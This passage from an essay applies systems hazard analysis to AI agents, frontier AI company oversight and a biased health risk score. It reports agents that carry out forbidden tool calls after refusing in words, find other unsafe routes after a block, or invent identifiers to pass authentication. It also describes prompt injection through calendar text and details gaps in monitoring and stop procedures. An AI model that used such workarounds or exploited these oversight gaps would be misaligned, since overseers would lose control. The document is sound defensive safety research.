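The analysis begins with the stakeholders. Doshi and colleagues ask what each one values and invert each value into a loss. They then look for behaviour that could cause the loss, decide whether it is important enough to prevent, and write a requirement. For the leaked appointment, the steps are:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Loss | Private information leaks |
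| Hazard | An email contains private information |
| Requirement | Notifications include only essential details of the event, and nothing private unless the user authorises it |
| Specification | An event's details, and anything derived from them, are private to people who do not attend it; no email may contain data that its recipient may not see |
| Enforced rule | Block private data from flowing into `send_email` |

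The most useful step is turning the requirement into a specification. Applying the requirement means judging which details are private, and a language model could easily misjudge an appointment from its title. The specification avoids this judgement by withholding the details of every event from anyone not attending, so software needs only the list of attendees to apply it. Bob may hear about the work meeting because he attends it, but not about the appointment. The rule protects the details of a lunch as strictly as those of a clinic visit, but the user can authorise exceptions.

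A second specification protects the other attendees, who could lose time if nobody tells them about a change. After every `update_event` call, the agent must send one email to each attendee. This requirement is harder to enforce than a ban, because software can simply refuse a forbidden call. To guarantee the emails, it must either send them itself or block the agent's other actions until the agent has sent them.

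Doshi and colleagues propose four responses to a tool call or a movement of data: block it, require it, allow it without asking, or ask the user. The software would choose among them using labels on the data and the tools. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools, currently offers only optional hints. Doshi and colleagues want every tool to declare what it can do, whether its data are confidential and whether its outputs are verified. A label may also be "unsure", in which case the user decides. A cautious supplier might use that label often, and Doshi and colleagues warn that people stop paying attention to frequent confirmation requests.

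Software also has to track private data as it passes through the language model. Tool results enter the model's context, the text it receives as input, and anything in the context may affect any word the model writes. The most cautious policy they mention forbids `send_email` after `list_events`. But the agent has to list events to find a conflict, and the second specification requires an email after every change, so an agent following both rules could never move a meeting. They also suggest hiding unrelated events while the model writes the email, or allowing approved templates. Having ordinary software fill in a template from the calendar would be safer still, but it would leave the language model with less to do.

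Doshi and colleagues do not test the tool calls against STPA's four types of unsafe control action. Three of the types apply to `send_email` (a single message has no duration), and they reveal two gaps:

| Type | Unsafe use of `send_email` | Do the specifications prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | The agent moves a meeting without telling an attendee | Yes |
| Provided | The email reveals an event that the recipient does not attend | Yes |
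| Provided | The email gives the wrong new time | No |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The email announces a change that the calendar then rejects | No |

### A model of the rules, and systems that enforce similar ones

Doshi and colleagues tested the idea in Alloy, a language for describing systems in logic. They modelled the tools, messages and labels, and the Alloy analyser searched every sequence of steps up to a limited size. Without the rules, the analyser quickly found sequences in which private data reached an outside email. With the rules and confirmations, it found none, and the agent could still reschedule an event and notify the participants.

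The test covered the logic of the rules, assuming that the labels are correct and that no call bypasses the check. It did not involve a running language model. Future work includes building the program that would intercept real tool calls, running trials with real tools, and measuring how often users would have to confirm something.

Other researchers have built programs of this kind. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) introduces Agent-C, which checks rules about the order of tool calls as the model generates them. According to *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), Agent-C achieved perfect conformance on retail and airline benchmarks, and AgentSpec, another system, prevented unsafe executions in over 90% of cases involving coding agents. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that such checks can also raise the share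 of tasks an agent completes, because they stop it from silently corrupting records in a way that makes the task impossible to finish.

*LEANGUARD* (2026) uses Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to verify its rules. The system let no forbidden call through on one benchmark. The guarantee holds only if every consequential call passes through the monitor and the software connecting the monitor to the outside world reports accurately. People also have to translate the written policy into formal rules, with help from a language model, and the proofs don't show whether those people left out a rule.

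STPA could help here, because a written policy covers only the dangers its writers thought of, but STPA won't find every danger either. In *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026), a team used a security version of STPA to defend an agent that supervised drones through a tool server. The team failed to anticipate 11 of the 21 attacks that an opposing team devised.

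### Why a language model is an awkward controller

The calendar agent's control actions are harder to list than the brake unit's, even though it has only three tools, because the body of an email is free text. Its replies to the user are also free text, and they may not match its tool calls. *Mind the GAP* (2026) tested six models with rules about forbidden actions. Under conditions that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 still carried out the forbidden action in 79.3% of the cases where it refused in words. An analyst therefore has to treat the reply and the tool call as separate control actions, and can't rely on the reply as feedback about the tool call.

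Instructions and data also reach the model in one stream. The description in a calendar invitation, for example, enters the agent's context as text alongside the developer's instructions, so the sender can include text that the model treats as an instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection. According to FDD (2026), an American think tank, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has concluded that language models have no clear boundary between instructions and data, so it may be impossible to remove injected instructions completely. In STPA's terms, someone outside the control structure can use a feedback channel to issue control actions. An altimeter reading, by contrast, may be wrong but can't contain an order to the autopilot. For an agent, the analyst has to ask who can write to each source of text.

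The agent's context is the closest thing it has to an up-to-date process model. Engineers can read the context, but a fact in it may still have no effect on the agent's next action. *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) compares this with fatigue in people. When an agent has more information than it can process, it can lose focus on earlier instructions, including safety instructions. The context can also be wrong about the tools. In one of the paper's examples, a tool labelled "deliver pizza" fires a cannon. An MCP label would mislead an agent in the same way if the supplier described the tool wrongly.

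Bellay and colleagues also warn that an agent may reject a forbidden action, rephrase it several times and eventually carry it out, or that it may take several steps that are harmless individually but dangerous together. They recommend giving data-heavy subtasks to separate agents, restricting inputs and outputs to a narrow language, and adding a step that examines the combined consequences of a plan. They report no experiments testing these proposals, and each extra agent adds another controller to analyse.

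A check on tool calls can block forbidden calls without stopping agents from attempting them. *Mind the GAP* found that enforcing the rules reduced leaks in all six models, by 6 to 31 percentage points, but detected no fall in attempts to make forbidden calls, though it could have missed a fall of less than about 10 points. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes agents that found other unsafe routes after a block, or invented user identifiers to get past an authentication check. Refused calls are therefore useful feedback for developers, who may otherwise learn only about the attempts that succeeded.

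### Applying STPA to a hazard-analysis tool

Analysts have begun using language models to draft STPAs. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) apply STPA to their own tool of this kind and call the result a meta-STPA. In their tool, a language model proposes losses, hazards and a control structure from a description of a system. Ordinary code then creates a slot for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe control action. The model must fill each slot or explain why that combination does not apply.

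The meta-STPA has five controllers: the language model, a validator that checks the draft, a voting harness that compares drafts from different models, an export gate, and an on-call engineer. The gate stops the tool from producing a PDF or sending an email while the draft contains errors, unless the engineer records a reason for overriding it. Tetteh and colleagues derived eight governance principles from the hazards they found, and linked each principle to a place in the code. Six of the hazards are:

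| Hazard | Response in the code |
|---|---|
| Nobody logs a call to the model | A log entry for every call |
| Two results come from different model versions | A record of the model and version |
| The tool's written principles change between runs | A digital fingerprint of the principles in use |
| The voting harness reports total disagreement because two models use different names for the same item | Matching by shared words instead of identical labels |
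| The tool emails a report with unresolved errors | The export gate |
| Someone alters the system description to steer the analysis | Handling the description as untrusted data |

Some of these don't quite meet the STPA Handbook's definition of a hazard. An unlogged call, for example, doesn't hurt anyone. The serious loss occurs when an engineer builds a brake or a pump from an analysis that missed something dangerous, and good records would only help an investigator find out why it was missed. Four of the eight principles concern what the tool records about its runs.

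Some of the principles also conflict. One requires a log detailed enough to reconstruct the tool's prompts and the model's responses, but another has the tool store only fingerprints of those texts by default, to protect sensitive information. A fingerprint can confirm that a text is the original, but nobody can recover the text from it. The engineer could also bypass the export gate by emailing the plain-text report, which the tool always writes so that the engineer can repair a faulty draft.

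### Testing the governance principles

Tetteh and colleagues first tested whether the tool would produce the principles again when it analysed a description of itself. A program searched the resulting hazards, unsafe control actions and constraints for keywords. When the tool ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4, the search found all eight governance principles and 18 of 21 other principles about the quality of the analysis. When it ran on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the search found three of the governance principles and 12 of the others. The Claude models also produced all eight governance principles for a separate tool that reviews code. Tetteh and colleagues conclude that a capable model can derive the principles from the tool's design.

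But the prompt in these runs already contained the principles. Seven of the eight governance principles are instructions to raise a particular unsafe control action, so a high score may mean only that the model followed its prompt. The runs without any principles are better evidence. In those runs, the two GPT models still raised an average of 4.7 of the eight across three runs, which suggests that an ordinary STPA finds many of these problems. The paper doesn't report the same test for the two Claude models.

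The comparison with hardware also gave mixed results. When the prompt contained the full set of eight principles, the GPT pair raised none of them for an automatic brake, an infusion pump or a drone's landing controller. In separate runs, however, Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 3.7 of the eight for the infusion pump. Pumps may well need logs and version records too, so the principles may be less specific to AI tools than Tetteh and colleagues believe.

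In another experiment, Tetteh and colleagues wrote 20 requests meant to provoke mistakes such as invented citations, and scored 300 responses from 0 to 2 for safety. The 21 principles about quality raised the average from 1.03 to 1.85. Adding the governance principles made no measurable difference. The researchers had expected this, because the requests did not test the log or the export gate, but it means they have not shown that the governance principles keep a bad analysis from reaching an engineer. No practising safety engineers scored the responses or the analyses. The researchers also report that an earlier result, in which stronger sets of principles produced steadily more governance findings, disappeared when they repeated the experiment under controlled settings.

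### Bad advice breaks no rule

Both studies place the constraint outside the model, as Hobbs and colleagues did for the neural network in their planned flight test. The flight supervisor could measure a distance, but software has no comparable measurement for judging whether a piece of advice is good.

Suppose the user asks the calendar agent whether the treatment can wait a month, and it wrongly says yes. The agent has called no tool and revealed nothing private. A complete log would record the answer but not make it safer. *LEANGUARD* acknowledges that no check on tools can catch harm in the text of a response, and *NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into checks on tool calls, leaves out rules about what an agent may say. Such harm does occur. Brown University's *New study* (2025) describes research that identified 15 ethical risks in chatbots acting as counsellors, including a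 false sense of empathy.

Software can still check some statements. If an email announces a new meeting time, a program can compare that time with the calendar. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, which shares two authors with the calendar study, applies STPA to a chatbot that recommends trails and adds controllers around the model, which it treats as unreliable. Such a controller could compare a recommendation with a list of closed trails. Judging whether a trail suits a particular walker would be harder, because the walker may not have mentioned a bad knee.

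For advice like this, the person is the controller and the chatbot's answer is feedback, as with a sepsis alarm that the doctor may ignore. In *Hazard Analysis for RAG-LLM Systems*, Charnetzki and Pomales (2025) model a chatbot that answers analysts' questions from a collection of documents this way. In their model, harm follows when the user acts on an answer or bases a decision on it. They list six hazard scenarios. In their fictional example, only a poor answer that nobody notices rates high for both technical risk and severity.

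Their remedies include showing an answer's source, vetting the answer, training users, and giving them a way to correct it or fall back on another method. Testers would have to watch people use the chatbot, because testing the model alone can't show whether a user would notice the mistake. These remedies are all controls in STAMP's broad sense, but none offers the kind of guarantee that Doshi and colleagues want for tool calls. They accept that some high-stakes work may call for an agent with very little autonomy, or no agent at all. A manager usually makes that choice before the first tool call, but neither Doshi and colleagues' analysis nor the meta-STPA includes the manager as a controller.

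## A coding agent inside a frontier AI company

Frontier AI companies let their own models write and change code. These coding agents may be able to alter the software that trains, tests and monitors AI models, including the software that supervises the agents themselves. Checking each tool call addresses only part of this danger, because safety also depends on how people decide what an agent may do, review its work and choose when to stop it.

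*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) includes those people in the analysis. It uses STECA to look for gaps in companies' published controls, STPA to find ways the controls could fail, and FRAM to study how working controls could weaken. Mylius had already applied STPA to a frontier AI system in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, and found that it can identify causes less structured methods may miss.

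### A company assembled from public documents

Carlucci and colleagues say a company has lost control when its people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt an AI's changes to code, infrastructure, evaluation or deployment in time to prevent serious harm. An ordinary bug counts only if it contributes to this loss of control. Their definition is narrower than that of some researchers, who use "loss of control" to mean that humanity permanently loses its power over AI.

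They drew the system boundary around an imaginary company, which they based on American and European law and on the safety frameworks, risk reports and blog posts of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The company already has many safeguards. It restricts access to its models' weights and runs some agents in sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what a program can reach. The agent may run commands from an approved list, but usually needs a person's permission for any others. A person also reviews the agent's code before it enters a shared codebase.

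Monitoring has three stages. An AI model reads the agent's sessions, including its written reasoning and tool calls, and flags suspicious sessions. A second automated stage discards most of the flags and summarises the rest. A small team then reads some of the summaries. In their own publications, OpenAI reported that its monitor covered about 99.9% of internal coding traffic, and Anthropic reported that its reviewers read roughly 30 summaries a week.

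Combining sources this way may make the imaginary company safer than any real one, because it can have one safeguard from OpenAI and another from Anthropic. Carlucci and colleagues present their findings as illustrations of what the methods can reveal and make no claim about any particular developer.

### Six losses and eight hazards

The analysts took the company and its executives as the stakeholders, and listed six losses:

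- loss of intellectual property or proprietary information
- failure to keep to the company's ethical standards or safety policies
- loss of reputation
- loss of revenue or shareholder value
- loss of regulatory compliance or legal standing
- loss of human control over internal infrastructure or the codebase

The listed losses mainly involve stolen information and lost control. Carlucci and colleagues leave out death and injury because they treat these as losses to society, which they place at a higher level than the company. They argue that mixing the two levels would blur the system boundary.

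That argument is weak because a loss can fall on people outside the system boundary, as in the STPA Handbook's example of a nuclear leak. The omission matters when losses conflict. Shutting down an agent to protect the public may cost the company revenue, and the list includes lost revenue but not harm to the public.

For each hazard, the team wrote a constraint to prevent it, another for detecting and ending it, and a third for recovering from any loss. The constraints for ending a hazard are the most specific to coding agents:

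| Hazard | What the company must do if it occurs |
|---|---|
| The AI has more permissions than its task requires | Revoke the extra permissions before the AI uses them |
| AI-generated work enters the company's systems without effective independent checks | Flag the work and stop it from spreading until someone has verified it |
| Only automated tools filter critical monitoring data before people see them | Give people access to the unfiltered data |
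| Safeguards do not match the model's actual capabilities or autonomy | Strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model |
| The AI works on a problem beyond those the company has validated it for | Halt the task or increase oversight |
| The AI acts faster than its overseers can detect problems and intervene | Slow the AI down or hold back its output |
| The AI influences the criteria, tools or data used to evaluate it | Quarantine the affected material until independent material can replace it |
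| Dependencies prevent a safe rollback or shutdown | Restore the ability to shut down before the AI continues |

At least two of these hazards seem to be present on an ordinary day at the imaginary company. Automated stages discard most of the monitor's flags before anyone on the review team reads them. A person reviews a suspicious case about 30 minutes after the interaction ends, and the agent may have done much more by then. These could be real weaknesses, but the company would need to know how much filtering and delay it can accept.

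The constraint on speed sets no limit, because it requires the time for detection and intervention to be "shorter than the AI system's operational velocity", which compares a time with a speed. Engineers could test a more specific rule, such as that no code written by the agent is deployed until the monitor has finished checking the session.

### Controls with no named owner

STECA requires a concept of operations, a document describing how people intend to run a system. AI companies do not publish one, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one from the public sources. They turned it into a model with 15 controllers and 21 rows. Each row records a controller, its control action, the controlled process and the feedback.

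They found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. The companies have published a fair amount about daily enforcement, such as sandboxes, monitoring and code review, and most of the gaps there concern quantities. For example, reviewers may not be able to keep up with the number of code changes. The companies have published much less about who sets the rules. Four control actions have no named person or team to carry them out:

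- maintaining the policy on which internal resources the model may access
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and producing quarterly summaries
- pausing, restricting or rerouting use of the model when confidence in it falls
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires the risk assessments and the incident reports. A company must report an incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent. Someone at the company presumably has these duties, but an outsider cannot find out who, or whether that person gets the necessary information in time.

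Access control, the list of approved commands, the sandbox, and the automated tests that flag changes to security-relevant code also lack a named author for the policies they enforce. Engineers might keep adding commands to the approved list because the agent's requests for permission slow them down. A code reviewer could reasonably approve each addition. But unless someone is responsible for the whole list, nobody may notice that the agent can now combine two individually harmless commands to delete a backup.

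Carlucci and colleagues also report an imbalance of authority. An executive safety officer can approve temporary use of a model inside the company before a full audit, but they found no named counterpart who can narrow its deployment. Their own model partly contradicts this, because in it the safety officer also makes decisions that "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment. The gap is therefore narrower than they report. Nobody is named as having the power to restrict a model already in use when confidence in it drops, which the company would need to do in an emergency.

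These gaps in the public record do not prove that any company lacks the control. A company might have a well-rehearsed shutdown procedure and keep the details private for security reasons. The analysts accept this, and ask companies either to disclose the missing element or to explain why their published rules make sense without it. Five of the 21 rows, including both of the safety officer's decisions, also have no published feedback channel, so outsiders cannot tell how the officer would learn that an approval had been a mistake.

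The team planned to compare the requirements with research, investigative reporting and whistleblowers' accounts, and to mark each requirement as evidenced, violated or unknown. The paper does not report how many received each verdict, so its STECA findings mainly concern what the companies have written about themselves.

### A stop command that comes too late

For the STPA, Carlucci and colleagues simplified the company to three controllers above the codebase. A safety and security oversight team can stop an instance (one running copy of the agent) or replace its output with a more trusted model's. A software engineer can also stop an instance, give it instructions by chat, or change its permissions. The agent acts on the codebase by writing code and running commands.

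They identified 22 unsafe control actions and say that a full analysis would find more. No controller in this diagram approves or rejects the agent's code changes, so an analyst using it would never consider when an approval is unsafe. This is a large omission because human review is among the company's main safeguards, and the list of hazards includes work that enters its systems without proper checks. The STECA and FRAM models do include code review.

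The paper follows one unsafe control action furthest, in which the oversight team stops the agent too late, after it has produced harmful output. The corresponding constraint is that the team must stop the agent before the harm occurs. Monitoring completed work cannot satisfy this constraint, because there may be nothing to detect until the agent has done something harmful. The company therefore also has to block dangerous actions as the agent attempts them, or hold the agent's output until someone has checked it. The imaginary company does some of both. It automatically blocks dangerous actions by its most autonomous agents, and it has code reviewed before merging it into a shared codebase.

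To find causes, the team used a newer version of step four that John Thomas, co-author of the STPA Handbook, proposed in 2024. It divides loss scenarios according to where the control loop fails:

| Where the loop fails | Example for a command to stop an agent |
|---|---|
| The controller has correct feedback but acts unsafely | The team knows it should stop the agent but has to wait for approval |
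| The feedback is wrong, late or missing | The alert waits in a queue |
| The right command does not get through properly | The command stops a different instance |
| The command gets through but the hazard continues | Programs that the agent started keep running |

The first two rows contain the causes that Carlucci and colleagues emphasise, and a late stop could easily involve both. In one possible case, an agent removes an access check early in a long task. The monitor reads the session after the task ends, and its alert joins a queue of mostly false alarms. A reviewer opens the alert half an hour later and recognises the problem, but company procedure requires a manager's approval before anyone stops the agent. The published figure of 30 minutes covers only the wait for human review, so the length of the task and the approval time add to the delay.

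By then, automated systems may also have copied the faulty code into other services. If so, stopping the agent would not undo the harm, and the company would need to reverse the change everywhere it had spread.

An on-call reviewer with authority to stop an agent immediately would remove the wait for approval. But stopping an agent that is working normally also counts as unsafe in the analysis. The command could interrupt the agent after it has deleted the old version of a file but before it has written the new one. Repeated false alarms could also make engineers less willing to cooperate with the oversight team. A useful requirement would therefore set a maximum time from alert to stop and have the company track unnecessary stops.

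STECA had found no one named as having the authority to pause or restrict a model, so the team had to assume in the STPA that the oversight team can stop an instance. At a real company, the oversight team might first have to persuade an executive, which would lengthen the delay.

A language model generated about 250 loss scenarios, which Carlucci and colleagues say were independently verified. Carlucci and colleagues found the list too detailed for such a simple diagram, so another instance of the model grouped the scenarios into 35 general types. These types are easier to read but less useful to an engineer. For example, "procedural delay" could apply to any organisation, so a company would still have to identify which approval takes too long.

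### Safeguards that weaken in ordinary use

For the FRAM analysis, Carlucci and colleagues modelled the work as six functions, where the output of one affects how people or machines perform another. Four cover the daily work: the developer's use of the agent, the agent's coding, code integration and monitoring. The other two are providing the infrastructure and setting policies.

Most of the influences converge when a reviewer decides whether to accept a code change. The reviewer has the developer's request, the agent's code and explanation, the company's review rules and perhaps a risk score from the monitor. Because monitoring happens after the session, the score may arrive after the reviewer has accepted the change. The team used these connections to derive four patterns that could lead to a loss of control.

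In correlated control drift, several safeguards weaken for the same reasons. Staff under pressure to work quickly grant more permission exceptions, remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and leave the review rules unchanged as the amount of code grows. Each decision may be sensible on its own, but the safeguards are supposed to compensate for each other's failures, and they do this less well when they weaken together.

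If the reviewer and the monitor each miss one harmful change in ten, and their misses are independent, one harmful change in a hundred gets past both. If each declines until it misses three in ten, nine in a hundred get past both, so tripling each safeguard's miss rate multiplies their combined miss rate by nine. Even more would get past both if they tended to miss the same changes, which is possible when AI models do part of both jobs.

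A model swap weakens monitoring suddenly rather than gradually, because the company calibrated the monitor to the previous model. The new agent may work faster or make different mistakes, and the old rules no longer fit. The company chooses the date of the upgrade, so it can anticipate the problem and could recalibrate the monitor first.

Codebase saturation develops over months. The agent reads the existing code before it writes more, so its own earlier work increasingly influences what it writes. An agent that tends to leave out a security check may also fail to test for it. As the agent's code, tests and documentation accumulate, reviewers and automated tools come to treat the omission as normal.

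In rationale-anchored review, a person reads the agent's explanation before or alongside its code. The reviewer then tends to confirm that the code matches the explanation, and may not consider whether the change was a good idea. Giving the reviewer more time would not necessarily help, because a convincing explanation can influence even a careful reviewer.

Carlucci and colleagues discarded two other patterns. The first was that the agent might leak information through the side effects of normal work, which they judged unrealistic given the company's security controls. The second was that the infrastructure supporting the safeguards might deteriorate, which turned out to be a matter of ordinary software quality management. Reporting these decisions makes the analysis easier to check. The first exclusion is less certain, though, because it depends on security controls whose effectiveness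 outsiders cannot verify, and a company with weaker controls should reconsider it.

FRAM is meant for observing work as people actually do it, but the team had access only to published descriptions of how the work is supposed to happen. The four patterns are therefore plausible hypotheses that nobody has yet confirmed at a company. FRAM also assumes that everyone is trying to do the job properly, so it does not cover an agent that adapts its behaviour to avoid oversight.

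Some of these patterns overlap with the STPA analysis, whose 35 types of loss scenario include excessive trust in the agent and growing tolerance of warning signs. FRAM adds an explanation of how one source of pressure can weaken several safeguards at once. The same team ran all three methods in parallel, so the study cannot show how much each would have found alone. Other analysts could also reasonably have modelled the company differently.

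### When people do not want to stop the system

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) covers more of the reasons why people might fail to control an AI. It uses a simple loop in which a human controller directs a process that contains an AI, and considers how the AI could cause each part of the loop to fail. Fillingham also worked on this study.

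A controller may know that a system should be shut down but be unwilling to do it. The company may earn much of its revenue from the system, hospitals or power grids may depend on it, or executives may have staked their reputations on it. A faster alert would not solve this problem. Barrett and colleagues also describe controllers who relax a restriction because no accident has happened, although they may only have been lucky.

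Other scenarios involve the controller's process model. Developers may underestimate an AI's capabilities and give it weak safeguards, or overestimate them and rely on it for work it cannot do. The study describes misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals its developers did not intend, in the same terms. The developers believe they have trained the AI to do one thing, but the reward favoured something slightly different, and their tests could not tell the two apart. Describing misalignment this way is useful because it leads the analyst to look for feedback that would have corrected the developers' belief. For the emergency brake in Chae and colleagues' study, the missing feedback was the speed of impact.

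The AI may also fail to carry out a command because it has other goals or, in a case Barrett and colleagues include, because obeying would put the system into a hazardous state. A designer who wants the AI to obey every command would have to ensure that no controller can issue a dangerous one by mistake.

The authors collected these scenarios in a table that analysts can use as prompts in step four of STPA. An analyst starts from a command that might fail and looks for features of AI that could cause the failure. A policymaker can instead start with a feature, such as speed, and look up what it could lead to. The authors tried the table on an imaginary intelligence agency whose AI agents search chats for bomb threats. They found the table straightforward to use, but they had written it themselves, so an outside analyst's experience would be better evidence.

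Some of the prompts also lead to causes that an engineer can't yet confirm. For example, "The AI has different goals" could appear in the analysis of almost any advanced model, and without a way to test for it, the practical response is to limit what the model can do.

The study covers only systems in operation. It leaves out managers and regulators above the controller, groups of agents, and AI systems that modify their own training. A frontier AI company may have all of these. Barrett and colleagues cite Elif Ayvali's *Beyond Alignment* (2025) as a demonstration that STPA can be applied while an AI system is still being built.

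They also recommend regular audits, and a review of safety controls whenever a system changes. Audits could detect the gradual drift that Carlucci's team describes, and a review before each model upgrade could prevent the sudden mismatch between the new model and its monitoring.

### What inside access would add

Someone inside a company could check whether the suspected problems exist:

| Suspected problem | Evidence inside the company |
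|---|---|
| Nobody can quickly restrict a model already in use | Who has the authority, and how long past restrictions took |
| Stop commands come too late | The times of each alert, human review and intervention |
| Safeguards weaken together | The number and age of permission exceptions, changes to alert thresholds, and code changes per reviewer over several months |
| Monitoring does not fit a new model | The dates of model upgrades and of tests on the monitor |
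| The agent's explanation influences reviewers | Faults found by reviewers with and without the explanation |

Most of this information should already exist in company records, though comparing reviewers would require an experiment. Internal data would also help prioritize the findings. Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank them because estimating likelihood and severity would require incident histories and other operational data that companies have not published. They recommend that companies publish summary figures and give the full data to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement, since details of monitoring could help an attacker.

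Independent evaluators have recently begun to work inside two of these companies. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, gives a reason for this in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself, for example on whether a company's monitors cover all its deployments. The argument for using STPA here is similar.

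Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had started giving "employee-like access" to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received equipment and workspace at the company. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), adds that their access roughly matches that of Anthropic's risk assessment team and that Anthropic does not pay METR for the work. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require it to remove certain categories of information.

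This is much more access than METR had before. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the company's internal risk report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review. With the new access, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but differed in finding it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

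An outside assessor may see evidence that the public cannot. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. This resembles the two levels of disclosure that Carlucci's team recommends, except that the company decides what to remove. The assessment was about how much AI speeds up the company's research. METR could probably use the same access to study late stop commands or old permission exceptions, but that would have to be a separate project.

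OpenAI's programme, announced in November, gives evaluators more limited tasks. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment evaluations, which test for behaviour such as deception. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them, including during internal deployment, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal such attempts. The work on reasoning could show how much the first stage of monitoring is likely to miss.

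Neither pilot focuses on code reviewers' workload or on who can restrict a model already in use. Drift over several months would be hard to observe in six weeks, unless the evaluators could read old logs. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the programme appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but also concludes that the programme falls short of that promise. Apollo Research did secure the right to explain the limits of its work publicly, so readers should be able to tell what its team could not examine.

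METR's arrangement with Anthropic therefore comes closer to what a full STPA or FRAM analysis would need. In STAMP's terms, though, evaluators mainly provide feedback. They could find that nobody on duty has the authority to restrict a model, but the company's leaders or a regulator would have to give someone that authority.

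## A health-care risk score that underestimated Black patients' needs: a CAST analysis

Analysts who study an AI accident from outside a company usually have much less evidence than evaluators inside it, who can check its procedures against its records. Pittaras and McGregor wrote in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (2022) that outsiders seldom know an incident's exact causes. Aviation has long had compulsory accident reports with published findings, but AI had no equivalent at the time.

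Walsh and Schulker, data scientists at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, used CAST to analyze a risk score that underestimated how ill Black patients were. American health systems used the score to choose patients for extra care. Walsh and Schulker presented their analysis in March and September 2025.

### A hundred incidents, sorted by loss and hazard

Walsh and Schulker began with a wider count. They used the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses, and selected cases in which AI played a meaningful part and a specific person or organisation suffered injury, loss or damage, or came close to it. They reduced 100 such incidents to 7 losses and 14 hazards. The most common were:

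| Losses | Where they mainly occurred | Common hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Death or injury; damage to property | Systems that move, such as vehicles, and some medical decision software | Coming too close to a person or object |
| Loss of freedom; loss of income or benefits | Software for social, judicial and workplace decisions | Imposing a sanction or withholding a benefit |

None of the losses or hazards is unique to AI, partly because a hazard's wording leaves out the cause. "The vehicle is too close to a pedestrian" describes the same hazard whether a person or a neural network is driving. Walsh and Schulker think AI may change the unsafe control actions, the scenarios behind them and the remedies. A team starting an STPA can still borrow hazards from older systems that did the same job.

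The count can't measure how common each harm is, because it depends on which incidents people notice and report. Requiring tangible harm probably also excludes many cases of humiliation or insult, which were among the concerns of the analysts who studied image generators.

### What the score did

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 124* involves "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complex health needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use a model to decide who gets them. *Incident 124* lists Optum, a health-services company, as the developer and an unnamed academic hospital as the user.

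CAST's first step is to assemble the events. The developers trained the model on past insurance claims to predict what each patient's care would cost, and used predicted cost as a stand-in for medical need. The hospital then ranked its patients by score. In Walsh and Schulker's account, patients above the 97th percentile entered the programme automatically, and those between the 55th and 97th were referred to a doctor, who decided whether to enrol them.

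*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, *Science*, 2019) found evidence of harm by comparing 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients at the hospital. At the 97th percentile of the risk score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. The study then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally sick. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

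The score passed one test of fairness and failed another. Both tests ask whether Black and White patients with the same score have the same outcome on average:

E[*Y* | *R*, Black] = E[*Y* | *R*, White]

Here *R* is the risk score, *Y* is the outcome and E means the average. If *Y* is the cost of care, the two sides are nearly equal. In the top 5% of scores, care in the following year cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. If *Y* is the number of chronic conditions, the two sides differ at every level of the score that matters for enrolment. A developer who checked the model only against the costs it was trained to predict would have found very little wrong.

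Both results are possible because hospitals and insurers spend less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues found a spending gap of $1,801 a year between Black and white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They suggest reasons other than lack of insurance, since everyone in the study was insured. These include transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients.

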